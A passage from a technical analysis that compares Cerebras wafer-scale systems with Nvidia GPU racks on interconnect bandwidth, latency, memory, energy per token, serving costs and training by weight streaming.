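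That is 3.3 times the 108 terabytes per second that the GPUs can send. The wafer still has a real advantage, but the correction removes almost all of the factor of 248. Even the smaller ratio slightly overstates Cerebras's advantage, because a Rubin GPU has about three times as much silicon as one of the wafer's fields, so more of its traffic can stay on the chip.

### Bandwidth across the middle

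The wafer's advantage disappears when data has to travel far. A line down the middle of a 949 by 949 grid cuts 949 links, so the wafer's bisection bandwidth is 949 × 11.2 gigabytes per second, or about 10.6 terabytes per second each way. In the rack, 36 GPUs can each send 1.5 terabytes per second to the other 36, for a total of 54 terabytes per second. The total would have been 65 under the specifications Nvidia first announced.

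The rack can therefore move about five times as much data from one half to the other as the wafer can. About a quarter of the rack's advertised total bandwidth is available across the middle in one direction, compared with about 1/5,000 of the wafer's.

The rack's figure assumes that the Rubin switches can pass every GPU's full bandwidth at once. The wafer's figure depends on a clock speed of 2.8 gigahertz, which comes from The Register. ServeTheHome reports only that the clock speed has doubled.

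Cerebras's advertised total offers a way to check the result without knowing the clock speed. Dividing 53.5 petabytes per second by 900,000 cores gives 59 gigabytes per second per core. At 2.8 gigahertz, four outgoing links provide 45 gigabytes per second, and adding the connection between each router and its own core brings this to 56, which is close. Two other ways of counting give different results:

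- If the total covers only the four outgoing links, each carries 14.9 gigabytes per second, and 14 terabytes per second can cross the middle.
- If the total covers both incoming and outgoing data on those four links, each carries 7.4 gigabytes per second each way, and 7 terabytes per second can cross the middle.

The wafer's bandwidth also depends on the grid's shape. If the grid were 750 by 1,200 cores, a line across the narrow direction would cut only 750 links, which would carry 8.4 terabytes per second at 2.8 gigahertz. None of these changes would bring the wafer close to the rack, which has about four to eight times the wafer's bandwidth if the grid is square.

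The gap is smaller for traffic sent to random destinations, because half of it stays on the side where it started. Only a quarter of the data crosses the middle in each direction, so the wafer can deliver at most four times its bisection bandwidth, or about 42 terabytes per second. The rack's limit is the 108 terabytes per second that its GPUs can send. Shuffling 40 gigabytes at random would take at least 0.9 milliseconds on the wafer and 0.4 on the rack.

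Divided among 900,000 cores, 42 terabytes per second is only 47 megabytes per second per core. A core can send data to one of its neighbours more than 200 times as fast, whereas speed on the rack depends little on which GPUs exchange data.

### Latency

Latency is the delay before data arrives, and it matters most for short messages. On an earlier Cerebras wafer, data moved one hop per clock cycle, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Wafer Scale Hardware Crushes High Performance Computing Workloads Including Machine Learning*. If the Turbo does the same at 2.8 gigahertz, a hop takes 0.36 nanoseconds. A message would then take about 0.34 microseconds to travel from side to side and 0.68 microseconds from corner to corner, if no other traffic delays it.

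In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured the equivalent delays on Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, the generation before Rubin. They passed a value back and forth between two GPUs, then subtracted the time each GPU spent reaching its own L2 cache, the large cache that all of a GPU's cores share. Writing to the other GPU took 0.792 microseconds and a round trip to the L2 cache took 0.306, so a value needs about 1.1 microseconds to get from one GPU to a core on another.

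A GPU core takes 0.306 microseconds to reach its own chip's cache and back. In that time, a message on the wafer could travel about 860 hops, most of the way across. The wafer's advantage is largest over short distances. A message reaches a neighbouring core thousands of times faster than it would travel between GPUs, but it reaches the far corner of the wafer only about 1.6 times faster.

Many programs also need an all-reduce, which adds numbers from every processor and gives each one the total. On the wafer, cores pass their numbers towards the centre from the left and right, adding them along the way, and then do the same from the top and bottom. The total travels back out to all the cores. SemiAnalysis reported that this took about 1 microsecond on the earlier wafer. On a 949 by 949 grid it takes roughly 1,900 hops, or about 0.7 microseconds at 2.8 gigahertz, plus the time for the additions.

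For GPUs, Shen and colleagues calculated a lower limit of 1.404 microseconds. This allows for one trip to the L2 cache to fetch the data, one write to the other GPUs, and another trip to the cache to read what arrived:

2 × 0.306 + 0.792 = 1.404

The limit doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, because it assumes that each GPU writes to all the others at once. Conventional software is slower because the GPUs first signal to each other that their data is ready, which takes more than a microsecond each time. Shen and colleagues combined the signal with the data and came within 7% of the limit. On four GPUs, their method took an average of 2.37 microseconds for small messages, compared with 11 microseconds for a standard method in Nvidia's library.

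The wafer is therefore about twice as fast as the best GPU software at this task, and more than ten times as fast as the standard method. It also combines numbers from 900,000 cores, whereas the GPU test starts with data that each GPU has already combined internally.

Cerebras says that when a system serves few users at a time, communication between GPUs can take as long as the computation. The test by Shen and colleagues suggests that communication takes a smaller share of the time for at least one model. Their faster all-reduce cut the time per token by 8.7% for a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, which implies that the slower all-reduces took about 11% of the original time.

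### SRAM against SRAM, and against HBM

The memory figures in the table are also for different kinds of memory. A wafer's SRAM has 31 times the bandwidth of the whole rack's HBM, but GPUs have SRAM too. Their SRAM holds the data they are working on, and their HBM holds everything else.

*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* lists 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory for a WSE-3 and 0.05 for an H100, a ratio of 880. This compares a whole wafer with a single chip, and the H100 figure matches the size of its L2 cache alone, without the smaller memories next to its arithmetic units. Xie and colleagues put the SRAM of a typical large processor in the hundreds of megabytes. If a Rubin GPU has 200 to 500 megabytes, the rack has 14 to 36 gigabytes, a third to four-fifths of one wafer's SRAM. A CS-4 would have roughly 4 to 9 times as much SRAM as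 the rack.

The difference in SRAM bandwidth is probably larger. Nvidia's specifications don't give a total, so this is a rough estimate. A Rubin GPU has 224 blocks of cores, called streaming multiprocessors. If each reads 128 bytes per cycle from its nearest shared memory at 2 gigahertz, the rack's total is about 4 petabytes per second. One wafer has about ten times as much and a CS-4 about 30 times. GPUs can work with less because they copy numbers into registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic units, and reuse them many times. This reuse works well for multiplying large matrices but badly for decode, which uses each weight only once per user.

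Nvidia also sells a machine that is much more like Cerebras's. Its Groq 3 LPX rack has 256 chips with about 500 megabytes of SRAM each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The total is 128 gigabytes, almost as much as the CS-4's 132. Tom's Hardware gives the SRAM bandwidth as about 80 terabytes per second per chip, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* gives 150. The rack's total bandwidth is therefore 20 or 38 petabytes per second, and the CS-4 has 6.3 or 3.4 times as much, respectively.

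This comparison is the best guide to what the uncut wafer itself contributes, because both machines use SRAM as their main memory. The Groq rack still has far more bandwidth between its pieces, at 640 terabytes per second across 256 chips. Each chip can send about 1.2 terabytes per second, four times as much as a whole wafer can.

A CS-4's SRAM has 93 times the bandwidth of the HBM in an NVL72 but less than 1% of the capacity. A wafer can read its entire memory in about a microsecond, while the GPUs need about 15 milliseconds to read theirs. But the 140-gigabyte model described earlier is slightly too large for a CS-4, and the NVL72 could hold more than 140 copies. An operator with large models or many users may therefore need several CS-4 racks to hold what fits in part of one NVL72.

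### Energy per bit

The table compares SIGOPS's rough estimates for a wafer and for separate chips with figures for two kinds of packaging, and gives the power each link would need to move one terabyte per second.

| Link | Energy per bit | Power at 1 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring parts of an uncut wafer | About 0.1 pJ | 0.8 W |
| Dies on a silicon interposer | About 0.25 pJ | 2 W |
| Dies on InFO_SoW, the carrier in Tesla's tile | 1.5–3 pJ | 12–24 W |
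| Separately packaged chips, over a board or cable | 10 pJ or more | 80 W or more |

The two middle rows are engineering estimates for the packaging technology. None of the four figures was measured on the WSE-3 Turbo or Rubin's NVLink, so the table can't show precisely how much energy either machine uses.

The wafer's energy figure also covers only a short distance. If 0.1 picojoules per bit is the energy for one hop between cores, crossing all 949 columns takes about 95 picojoules per bit, as much as a fairly inefficient cable uses. If it covers the distance from one printed field to the next, crossing the wafer's 12 columns of fields takes about 1 picojoule per bit.

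If moving a bit one hop took 0.1 picojoules, running every link at the advertised total of 53.5 petabytes per second would take about 43 kilowatts, leaving little or none of the wafer's power supply for arithmetic. This suggests that a hop takes less energy than that. Alternatively, the wafer may be unable to run all its links at full speed at once, in which case no program could reach the advertised bandwidth.

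NVLink's power use is low relative to its energy per bit because it carries much less data than the wafer does. At full speed, the GPUs send 108 terabytes per second, and each bit crosses one link to a switch and another to its destination. At 10 picojoules per bit for each link, this takes about 17 kilowatts, or a tenth of the rack's power. Keeping all that traffic on one piece of silicon would save at most those 17 kilowatts plus the power used by the switches' own circuits. The saving would be larger if NVLink needs 20 or 30 picojoules per bit.

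### At the edge of the wafer

The GPU has much more bandwidth than the wafer for data leaving the silicon. A WSE-3 Turbo can send 300 gigabytes per second, a fifth of what one Rubin GPU can send over NVLink. The main reason is that Cerebras would have to repeat any extra transmitters in every reticle field. Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips had 130 times the WSE-3's bandwidth per millimetre of edge.

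A Rubin GPU can read its own HBM about 13 times as fast as it can receive data from other GPUs, while a wafer can read its SRAM 144,000 times as fast as it can receive data from outside. A GPU can therefore use other GPUs' memory with a moderate loss of speed, but a wafer has to hold almost all the data it needs.

The wafer also has to do much more arithmetic for each byte it exchanges. At 31 petaflops, it performs about 100,000 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, compared with about 2,700 for a Rubin GPU at the same precision. If a job needs to send more than one byte per 100,000 operations, the wafer's arithmetic units will sit idle part of the time.

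The bandwidth between two CS-4 wafers is about 35 times lower than across the middle of one. The links between wafers have a delay of 2 microseconds, in which a message on a wafer could travel 5,600 hops. That delay is also nearly twice as long as the 1.1 microseconds between two GB200 GPUs. These specifications don't support StorageReview's claim that the links let several wafers operate with "near-monolithic cohesion".

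The same limit applies to whole racks. Nvidia lists 32.4 terabytes per second of network bandwidth for the NVL72, counting both directions, so 16.2 terabytes per second can leave the rack. At most 0.9 terabytes per second can leave a CS-4, and less if its wafers also use those links to communicate with each other.

### Which traffic suits which machine

The wafer works best when each core mostly needs data from its neighbours and everything fits in SRAM. Many physical simulations are like this, because the state of each point in a grid depends on the points around it. The wafer also suits programs that repeatedly add up a few numbers from every core, because delay matters more than bandwidth for those sums.

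The rack is better at work that sends a lot of data between distant processors, or that needs more than a few dozen gigabytes of memory. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. If these are on different GPUs, any GPU may have to send data to any other. Cerebras tries to avoid sending this data between wafers by keeping all of a layer's subnetworks on one wafer, but a very large layer may not fit.

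When a model needs several wafers, Cerebras gives each wafer different layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Only the activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, have to cross the edge. If each token's activations consist of 8,192 two-byte numbers, sending them takes about 0.05 microseconds at 300 gigabytes per second, so the 2-microsecond delay matters far more than the bandwidth. Even a prompt of 96,300 tokens produces only about 1.6 gigabytes, which takes 5 milliseconds to send.

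Dividing every layer among the wafers would be much slower. The wafers would typically combine their results twice per layer, so an 80-layer model would need 160 exchanges. For the same prompt, each wafer would send at least 250 gigabytes, which would take more than 0.8 seconds. A Rubin GPU could send the same amount over NVLink in under 0.2 seconds. Cerebras is therefore largely limited to dividing a model by layer, while GPU operators can also divide the layers themselves.

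## Serving large language models: speed, throughput and energy per token

A company that serves a language model has to balance interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives, against throughput, the total number per second that the hardware produces for all users. Xie and colleagues compare this to choosing between a Ferrari and a bus. Cerebras's wafers answer a single user much faster than GPUs do, but GPUs have the memory to serve many more people at once.

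### One user or many

The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples has 140 gigabytes of weights and a KV cache of 0.33 megabytes per token. If each user's conversation is 10,000 tokens long, each cache takes up 3.3 gigabytes.

A Rubin GPU reads its HBM at about 19.4 terabytes per second. To produce a token for one user, it has to read the weights and the cache, which takes 7.4 milliseconds and limits the speed to about 136 tokens per second. With 45 such users, the most it has room for, the GPU reads 288 gigabytes at each step, which takes 14.8 milliseconds. Each user then gets about 68 tokens per second, half the single-user speed, but the total throughput is just over 3,000 tokens per second, 22 times as high as with one user.

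Batching makes the arithmetic intensity of the weights 45 times as high but doesn't raise that of the caches. The GPU slows down as the batch grows because it has to read more cache data.

Four WSE-3 wafers can hold the same weights. Their SRAM can supply all the data for a token in about 7 microseconds, so memory bandwidth no longer limits the speed, and the time spent moving data between cores and wafers matters more. A larger batch would increase throughput little, because even one user's decode step can in theory keep the arithmetic units busy. The weights leave 36 gigabytes free, enough for only 10 users. The four wafers draw about 100 kilowatts, compared with about 2.5 for the GPU.

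### Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

The largest models need dozens of wafers. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, worked through an example with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has about 3 trillion parameters (2.8 trillion, more precisely) and 93 layers. The calculation has four steps:

1. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, or about 16 gigabytes per layer.
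2. In 24 of the layers, the KV cache grows with every token. Cerebras puts each of these on its own wafer, which leaves 28 gigabytes for caches.
3. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which keeps a small, fixed amount of data per request however long the text is. Two of these layers fit on a wafer, so they need 35 wafers.
4. The total is 24 + 35, or 59 wafers.

The wafers form a pipeline. At 2 microseconds per hop, the links add 118 microseconds to each trip through all 59 wafers and back to the start. Cerebras advertises 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more for models of this size. If each trip produces one token, the links account for 12% of the time per token at 1,000 tokens per second and 24% at 2,000.

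Every request needs a cache on each of the 24 full-attention wafers, so the 28 gigabytes left on one of them limits how many requests the whole cluster can handle at once. Chieng assumes requests of 256,000 tokens and one byte per stored number. Kimi K3 compresses its cache with a method introduced by DeepSeek, whose V3 model stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. If Kimi K3 stores the same amount, a request needs about 0.15 gigabytes per wafer, and the cluster can handle about 190 requests at once. With requests of a million tokens, it could handle 48.

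Chieng also explains that Cerebras sends many requests through the pipeline at once, so that each wafer works on a different request or small group of requests. This answers the common objection that 58 wafers must sit idle while one works. With 190 requests, each of the 59 wafers would have about three. But Xie and colleagues point out that a pipeline needs at least one group of requests per stage to stay full. With 48 requests of a million tokens each, at least 11 wafers would always be idle. In production, Cerebras divides the work into more than 59 stages, so it needs even more requests to keep them all busy.

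The cluster runs out of cache space long before it runs out of arithmetic capacity. If each token uses 100 billion of the model's parameters, with two operations per parameter, generating 1,000 tokens per second for each of 190 requests would take 38 petaflops. That is less than 3% of the dense speed of 59 WSE-3 Turbo wafers.

### Power and energy per token

Fifty-nine wafers take up 20 CS-4 racks, which would draw 2.4 to 2.8 megawatts at The Register's estimate of 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack. A single Vera Rubin NVL72 rack could hold the weights nearly 14 times over. Nvidia's figures imply that this rack draws 180 kilowatts, while Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* gives about 240 to 250 kilowatts for racks of that class. The wafers would therefore draw roughly 10 to 16 times as much power as the Nvidia rack.

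An operator has to provide that much power to serve Kimi K3 at all. Energy per token is power divided by throughput, so it also depends on how many users share the machine. For comparison, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, gives some GPU measurements from Nvidia's GB300 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin.

Sixteen GPUs serving one user generated 118 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, raised this to 370. The vLLM project reported more than 2,000 tokens per second per GPU when serving many users.

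The table converts these speeds into rough energy figures. It assumes 2.6 megawatts for the wafers and 140 kilowatts for a full GB300 rack.

| Kimi K3 on | Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 wafers | 1 | 1,000 | 2,600 J |
| 59 wafers | 190 | 190,000 | 14 J |
| 16 GB300 GPUs, speculative decoding | 1 | 370 | 84 J |
| 72 GB300 GPUs | Many | 144,000 | 1 J |

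The wafer rows are calculated from Cerebras's advertised speed and the memory limit above, not measured. They assume full power, although idle wafers would draw less, and leave out the energy for prefill. The last row may be too favourable to the GPUs, because vLLM doesn't specify whether its throughput includes prompt tokens or how long the prompts were.

Even so, the differences are large enough to be informative. A nearly empty pipeline wastes a great deal of energy. A full one might use less energy than GPUs tuned for a single user, though the GPUs' 84 joules would fall quickly if a few more users shared them. For users who can wait, a GPU rack probably uses much less energy than the wafers. These GPUs didn't reach 1,000 tokens per second per user, so no comparison is possible at that speed.

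### How much faster than GPUs?

Cerebras (2026) says the CS-4 generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Cerebras says this is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems, which implies that the GPUs ran at about 147 tokens per second. It doesn't name the GPU systems or give the number of wafers, number of simultaneous users or prompt length behind its own figure.

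That GPU baseline looks slow. The GPUs in vLLM's test reached 370 tokens per second on a model more than 20 times as large, and 4,400 tokens per second is only 12 times that. Cerebras was probably comparing its system with a GPU service that handles many users rather than one tuned for speed. Customers may well be choosing between those two in practice, but the factor of 30 partly reflects how operators run their GPUs.

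Faster memory is also only part of the wafer's advantage. Sixteen GB300 GPUs can read about 128 terabytes per second, so even if each Kimi K3 token needed 100 gigabytes of weights, reading them would take less than a millisecond. But at 118 tokens per second, each token took 8.5 milliseconds. Most of that time probably went on exchanging data between GPUs and starting thousands of small calculations. Better software can shorten these delays. In vLLM's tests with speculative decoding, one change to how the program prepares data for the model's linear-attention layers cut the total delay by 6%.

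Independent evidence is limited. Cerebras attributes its 30-times comparison to "Artificial analysis and internal benchmarking", without separating its own measurements from those of Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that measures the speed of AI services. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reported that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens per second, nearly 7 times as fast as GPU clouds.

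OpenAI sells the best-known service on Cerebras hardware. Its Ultrafast mode, which went live in August 2026, runs the GPT-5.6 Sol model roughly 14 times faster, according to The Next Web. Because customers use the service, it is better evidence that wafers can serve a leading model quickly than the gpt-oss-120b result is. But the speedup is hard to compare with other systems without a speed in tokens per second.

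InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, measures throughput at a range of speeds per user, which is the comparison buyers need. Its results vary widely between GPUs, so the choice of baseline matters. A GB300 rack had 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times at 120. Xie and colleagues wrote in May that Cerebras's speeds would be far higher than those of the hardware InferenceX tests. Measuring wafers in the same way would show how many users they can serve at each speed.

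In August, Cerebras extrapolated from internal tests that the CS-4 could exceed 1,000 tokens per second on future models with more than 10 trillion parameters. Its product page *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* raises the size to 50 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, a 50-trillion-parameter model needs at least 568 wafers. The links between them would alone add 1.14 milliseconds to each trip through the wafers, allowing at most about 880 trips per second. Cerebras could reach 1,000 tokens per second only if each trip produced more than one token, as speculative decoding does, or if the weights took up fewer bits.

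The same limit applies to the CS-5's target of up to 10,000 tokens per second for one user. At that speed, each token takes 100 microseconds, or 50 hops at the CS-4's best delay, so the target suits models that fit on a few wafers. Cerebras also promises up to 3 million tokens per megawatt, according to ServeTheHome. If this means tokens per second, each token would take a third of a joule, about a fortieth of the estimate for a full Kimi K3 pipeline. Cerebras is therefore probably assuming either a much smaller model or a large gain from the new wafer.

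### Ten times the throughput per watt

Cerebras also says the "CS-4 solution" delivers up to 10 times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. The hardware alone can't produce this gain, because the CS-4 runs the same silicon at twice the clock speed, which at best doubles each wafer's throughput, and power nearly doubles as well.

Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, put the power draw of a CS-4 rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 42 to 45 per wafer, compared with 23 for a CS-3. Twice the throughput for 1.8 to 2 times the power raises throughput per watt by 2 to 10%, which they call "at best a slight improvement". If the CS-3 draws 27 kilowatts, the highest published figure, the gain is still no more than 30%.

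Cerebras's claim compares the CS-4 with the CS-3, so the power draw of other companies' racks is irrelevant to it. The Next Web nevertheless suggested that the claim had "somewhere plausible to start from" because the CS-4 rack draws about half as much power as comparable AMD and Nvidia racks.

Two other explanations are more likely. The first is that the "solution" includes separate chips for prefill. AMD and Cerebras claim a fivefold gain from that arrangement, and adding the hardware improvement would bring the total gain to between 5 and 6.5 times.

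The second is that Cerebras compared the two systems at a speed the CS-3 could barely reach. Suppose a CS-3 cluster can give each user 2,000 tokens per second only when it is serving very few users. A CS-4 cluster could serve many more users at that speed, so its throughput per watt might be ten times as high. At 500 tokens per second, the two might have nearly equal throughput per watt. Cerebras's chart caption supports this reading, since it describes the gain as an expansion of the "ultrafast inference frontier". The caption also cites "internal benchmarking and projections" as the source, so at least part of the claim was a forecast.

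### Cost and long prompts

SemiAnalysis has made the most detailed case against using wafers for large models. In May, Xie and colleagues calculated that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five GB300 racks. The racks would have about 100 terabytes of HBM, and the wafers about 1 terabyte of SRAM. Either set could hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but its weights would take up most of the SRAM and less than 1% of the HBM. The remaining HBM would let the racks serve far more users.

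In August they estimated that the same model, with a limit of a million tokens per request, needs at least 20 wafers, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Forty wafers would cost over $20 million, or about $500,000 each, and draw a megawatt. The real price is probably higher, because SemiAnalysis estimated that the parts alone for a CS-3 and its memory server cost $450,000. At that parts cost, the 59 wafers for Kimi K3 would cost about $27 million, or $140,000 for each of 190 simultaneous requests.

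Long prompts make the problem worse. Xie and colleagues found that almost half of the 432,000 coding requests they collected were longer than 128,000 tokens, then the limit on Cerebras's public services. They say Cerebras designed its service around an average of 64,000 tokens, and argue that this average was low partly because the limit excluded longer requests. In August they expected OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to 256,000 tokens on Cerebras, instead of the full million, to save memory.

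Cerebras has partly answered these objections. Chieng's example shows that compressed caches and linear attention make requests of 256,000 tokens manageable. Xie and colleagues had already conceded that compression might make wafers attractive for models with more than a trillion parameters, and had expected such models to run below 1,000 tokens per second with million-token contexts. By August they thought the CS-3 could reach 2,000 tokens per second on leading models, and the CS-4 nearly 4,000.

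The cost objection is harder to answer with engineering, so Cerebras argues that customers will pay more for fast tokens. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that was supposed to run 2.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on this mode in April 2026, and kept using it after the measured speedup had fallen to about 1.75 times. At six times the price, hardware that costs five times as much per token could still be more profitable. But SemiAnalysis is one unusually keen customer, and the premium could shrink as more companies offer fast services.

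### Prefill on other chips

Cerebras can also reduce the cost of each token by using wafers only for decode. Prefill, which processes the prompt, needs arithmetic more than memory bandwidth, and wafers have much less of an advantage in arithmetic. Xie and colleagues put a whole WSE-3 at 15.6 dense petaflops and a single GB300 GPU at 15. The GPU figure is for 4-bit numbers and the wafer's is for 16-bit, so they aren't fully comparable, but many services now run at 4 bits. One or a few GPUs could do a wafer's prefill work with far less power.

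In a mixed system, a GPU or similar chip processes the prompt and builds the KV cache. It sends the cache over the network to the wafers, which generate the answer. Cerebras has announced three such pairings in 2026:

- In March, Amazon (2026) said it would combine servers based on its Trainium chips with CS-3 systems and offer them through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models.
- In July, AMD (2026) announced a combination of its Helios racks with Cerebras's wafers.
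- On December 1, Nvidia and Cerebras agreed to use GB300 racks for prefill and CS-3 systems for decode. According to Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, customer deployments have started, and the companies plan to add Vera Rubin, CS-4 and CS-5 systems in 2027.

The Nvidia agreement is the most surprising, because The Next Web had written in August that Cerebras would work with everyone in AI hardware except Nvidia. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026).

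AMD expected its pairing with Cerebras to produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as wafers alone at a similar speed per user. The two companies modelled this figure for Kimi K2.6. In November, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reported that a system with AMD GPUs was in production and delivered five times as many tokens per megawatt.

A gain that large requires wafers that were spending most of their time on prompts. If prefill takes up a fraction f of the wafers' time, and the extra GPUs add a fraction g to the power, the gain in tokens per watt is

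1 / ((1 − f)·(1 + g))

With g at 25%, a fivefold gain means f was 84%. This is plausible for coding agents, which read very long prompts and often write short answers. For a chatbot whose wafers spend only 20% of their time on prompts, the same GPUs would produce no gain.

Dividing the hardware is also risky because an operator fixes the ratio of prefill to decode chips when ordering them, but the best ratio changes. As Xie and colleagues note, models that reason at length increased the demand for decode, and agents that reuse cached prompts then reduced the demand for prefill. A GPU operator can move chips from one job to the other, but wafers are poorly suited to prefill. When Cerebras announced the Amazon pairing, it recommended separate systems for large, stable workloads but wrote that the undivided approach was still ideal for most customers because they run a mix of workloads.

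Sending the cache delays the first token, so, as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) observes, the network is on the critical path. The delay is small for compressed caches. In the Kimi K3 example, each full-attention wafer receives 0.15 gigabytes, which takes about a millisecond over a CS-3's links. For the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, with an uncompressed cache and a 96,300-token prompt, the GPUs would send 8 gigabytes to each of four wafers. This would add at least 53 milliseconds, unless the GPUs started sending the cache before they finished the prompt.

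ServeTheHome suggests that Cerebras's wafer could do better in these pairings, as a specialised decode machine beside GPUs, than as a replacement for them.

### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is the strongest evidence that companies will pay for speed. The contract, signed in December 2025, covers 750 megawatts of capacity, which Cerebras will deliver in stages. Each stage runs for three or four years and can be extended to five. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts.

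At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, and Xie and colleagues attribute essentially all of it to OpenAI. The total includes OpenAI's reimbursements for costs such as rent and electricity, so it overstates what OpenAI is paying for computing.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received the right to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing, most of them only as Cerebras delivers capacity. At the value Cerebras gave them at the end of 2025, the shares are worth about $2.7 billion, equivalent to a discount of roughly 10% on the contract. Because OpenAI profits if Cerebras succeeds, the size of the deal reflects more than its demand for fast tokens.

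OpenAI has since made more ambitious use of the hardware. Its first model on Cerebras, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, came out in February 2026. OpenAI described it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it accepted only text, up to 128,000 tokens, according to Willison (2026). In July, Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum still said in *AMD Cerebras partner on specialized AI inference* that OpenAI "hasn't been able to serve GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras at scale". Ultrafast mode went live a few weeks later.

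Capacity will probably remain scarce. All 750 megawatts could power about 290 clusters of CS-4 racks running models the size of Kimi K3. At 190 requests per cluster, they could serve about 55,000 requests of 256,000 tokens at a time. Shorter prompts would raise that number, and the power used for cooling would lower it. Burke said 10 million of OpenAI's agent users were waiting for fast service. Most wouldn't need an answer at the same moment, but OpenAI would still have to ration the service, charge a high price for it or run smaller models.

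## Training and scientific simulation on wafers

Fast decoding depends on keeping a model's weights in the wafer's SRAM. Training needs far more memory because the system must also store a gradient for each weight, which shows how to adjust it, and the running averages that the optimizer uses to make the adjustments. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* puts the total at 8 to 16 gigabytes per billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need 560 to 1,120 gigabytes, which would take the SRAM of 13 to 26 WSE-3 wafers. Cerebras stores all of this data outside the wafer and sends in the weights as the wafer needs them, a method it calls weight streaming.

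### Weight streaming

The weights sit in MemoryX, a set of servers with DRAM and flash memory, according to *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). A network called SwarmX connects MemoryX to the wafers. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on an Arabic and English language model, describes how the two work together. One training step goes as follows:

1. MemoryX sends out the weights of the first layer, and SwarmX delivers a copy to every wafer.
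2. Each wafer applies the layer to its own share of the training text and passes the results to the next layer, whose weights arrive in turn.
3. After the last layer, the wafers compare the model's predictions with the real text and work backwards. MemoryX sends the weights again, and each wafer calculates their gradients.
4. SwarmX adds together the gradients from all the wafers on the way back to MemoryX.
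5. MemoryX updates the weights, and the next step begins.

Every wafer runs the same model on different data (data parallelism). GPU operators usually also have to divide a large model among their chips. With weight streaming, an operator can add wafers by changing one setting, according to *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), Cerebras's report on its first family of language models.

A wafer can eliminate communication between chips during training only for small models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* says that a wafer does this because the entire model stays on one piece of silicon, but with weight streaming, every weight enters the wafer twice per step and every gradient leaves it once.

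### Hiding the transfer behind a large batch

A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 gigabytes of weights, which take 0.93 seconds to send through a WSE-3's 150-gigabyte-per-second connection. The weights must be sent once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, so the two passes take at least 1.87 seconds. The wafer can send out gradients during the backward pass without adding time, because Ethernet carries data in both directions at once.

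The wafer can do arithmetic while the weights arrive, so the transfer costs nothing if the arithmetic takes longer. The forward pass needs about two operations per weight for each token. For a model with P two-byte weights, T tokens on each wafer, a speed of F operations per second and a connection of B bytes per second, the two times are:

- Transfer: 2P/B
- Arithmetic: 2PT/F

Loading the weights and computing with them take equal time when T = F/B, where T is the number of tokens per wafer, F is the arithmetic speed and B is the bandwidth for loading weights. For a WSE-3 with a dense speed of 15.6 petaflops, that is 104,000 tokens, or about 13 sequences of 8,192 tokens, regardless of model size. With only 10,000 tokens per wafer, the arithmetic units would be idle for about 90% of the forward pass. The backward pass needs half as many tokens because it does twice as much arithmetic per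 weight. Real programs run below peak speed, which also lowers the threshold, to 42,000 tokens at 40% of peak.

A large batch creates a different memory problem, because the backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass. The larger Jais 2 model has 68 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers. If 64 wafers share its initial batch of 960 sequences, each wafer handles 15. Storing just one set of outputs per layer for those 15 sequences would take 120 gigabytes, three times the SRAM on each of the WSE-2 wafers that trained the model. Cerebras's software can recalculate activations, move them to outside servers and fetch them later, or process the batch in smaller groups. Recalculating requires more arithmetic, and the other two options put more traffic on the wafer's connection.

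### What has run on wafers

Cerebras trained seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on a cluster of 16 CS-2 systems called Andromeda. Each CS-2 contains a WSE-2, which runs at 7.5 petaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic. By the formula above, the WSE-2 needs about 50,000 tokens per wafer to hide the transfer. All the runs in the table had more than that, assuming that 64 systems shared each Jais 2 batch.

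| Model | CS-2 systems | Tokens per wafer | Published efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 1 | 246,000 | Baseline |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 4 | 270,000 | 96% of baseline |
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 16 | 133,000 | 105% of baseline |
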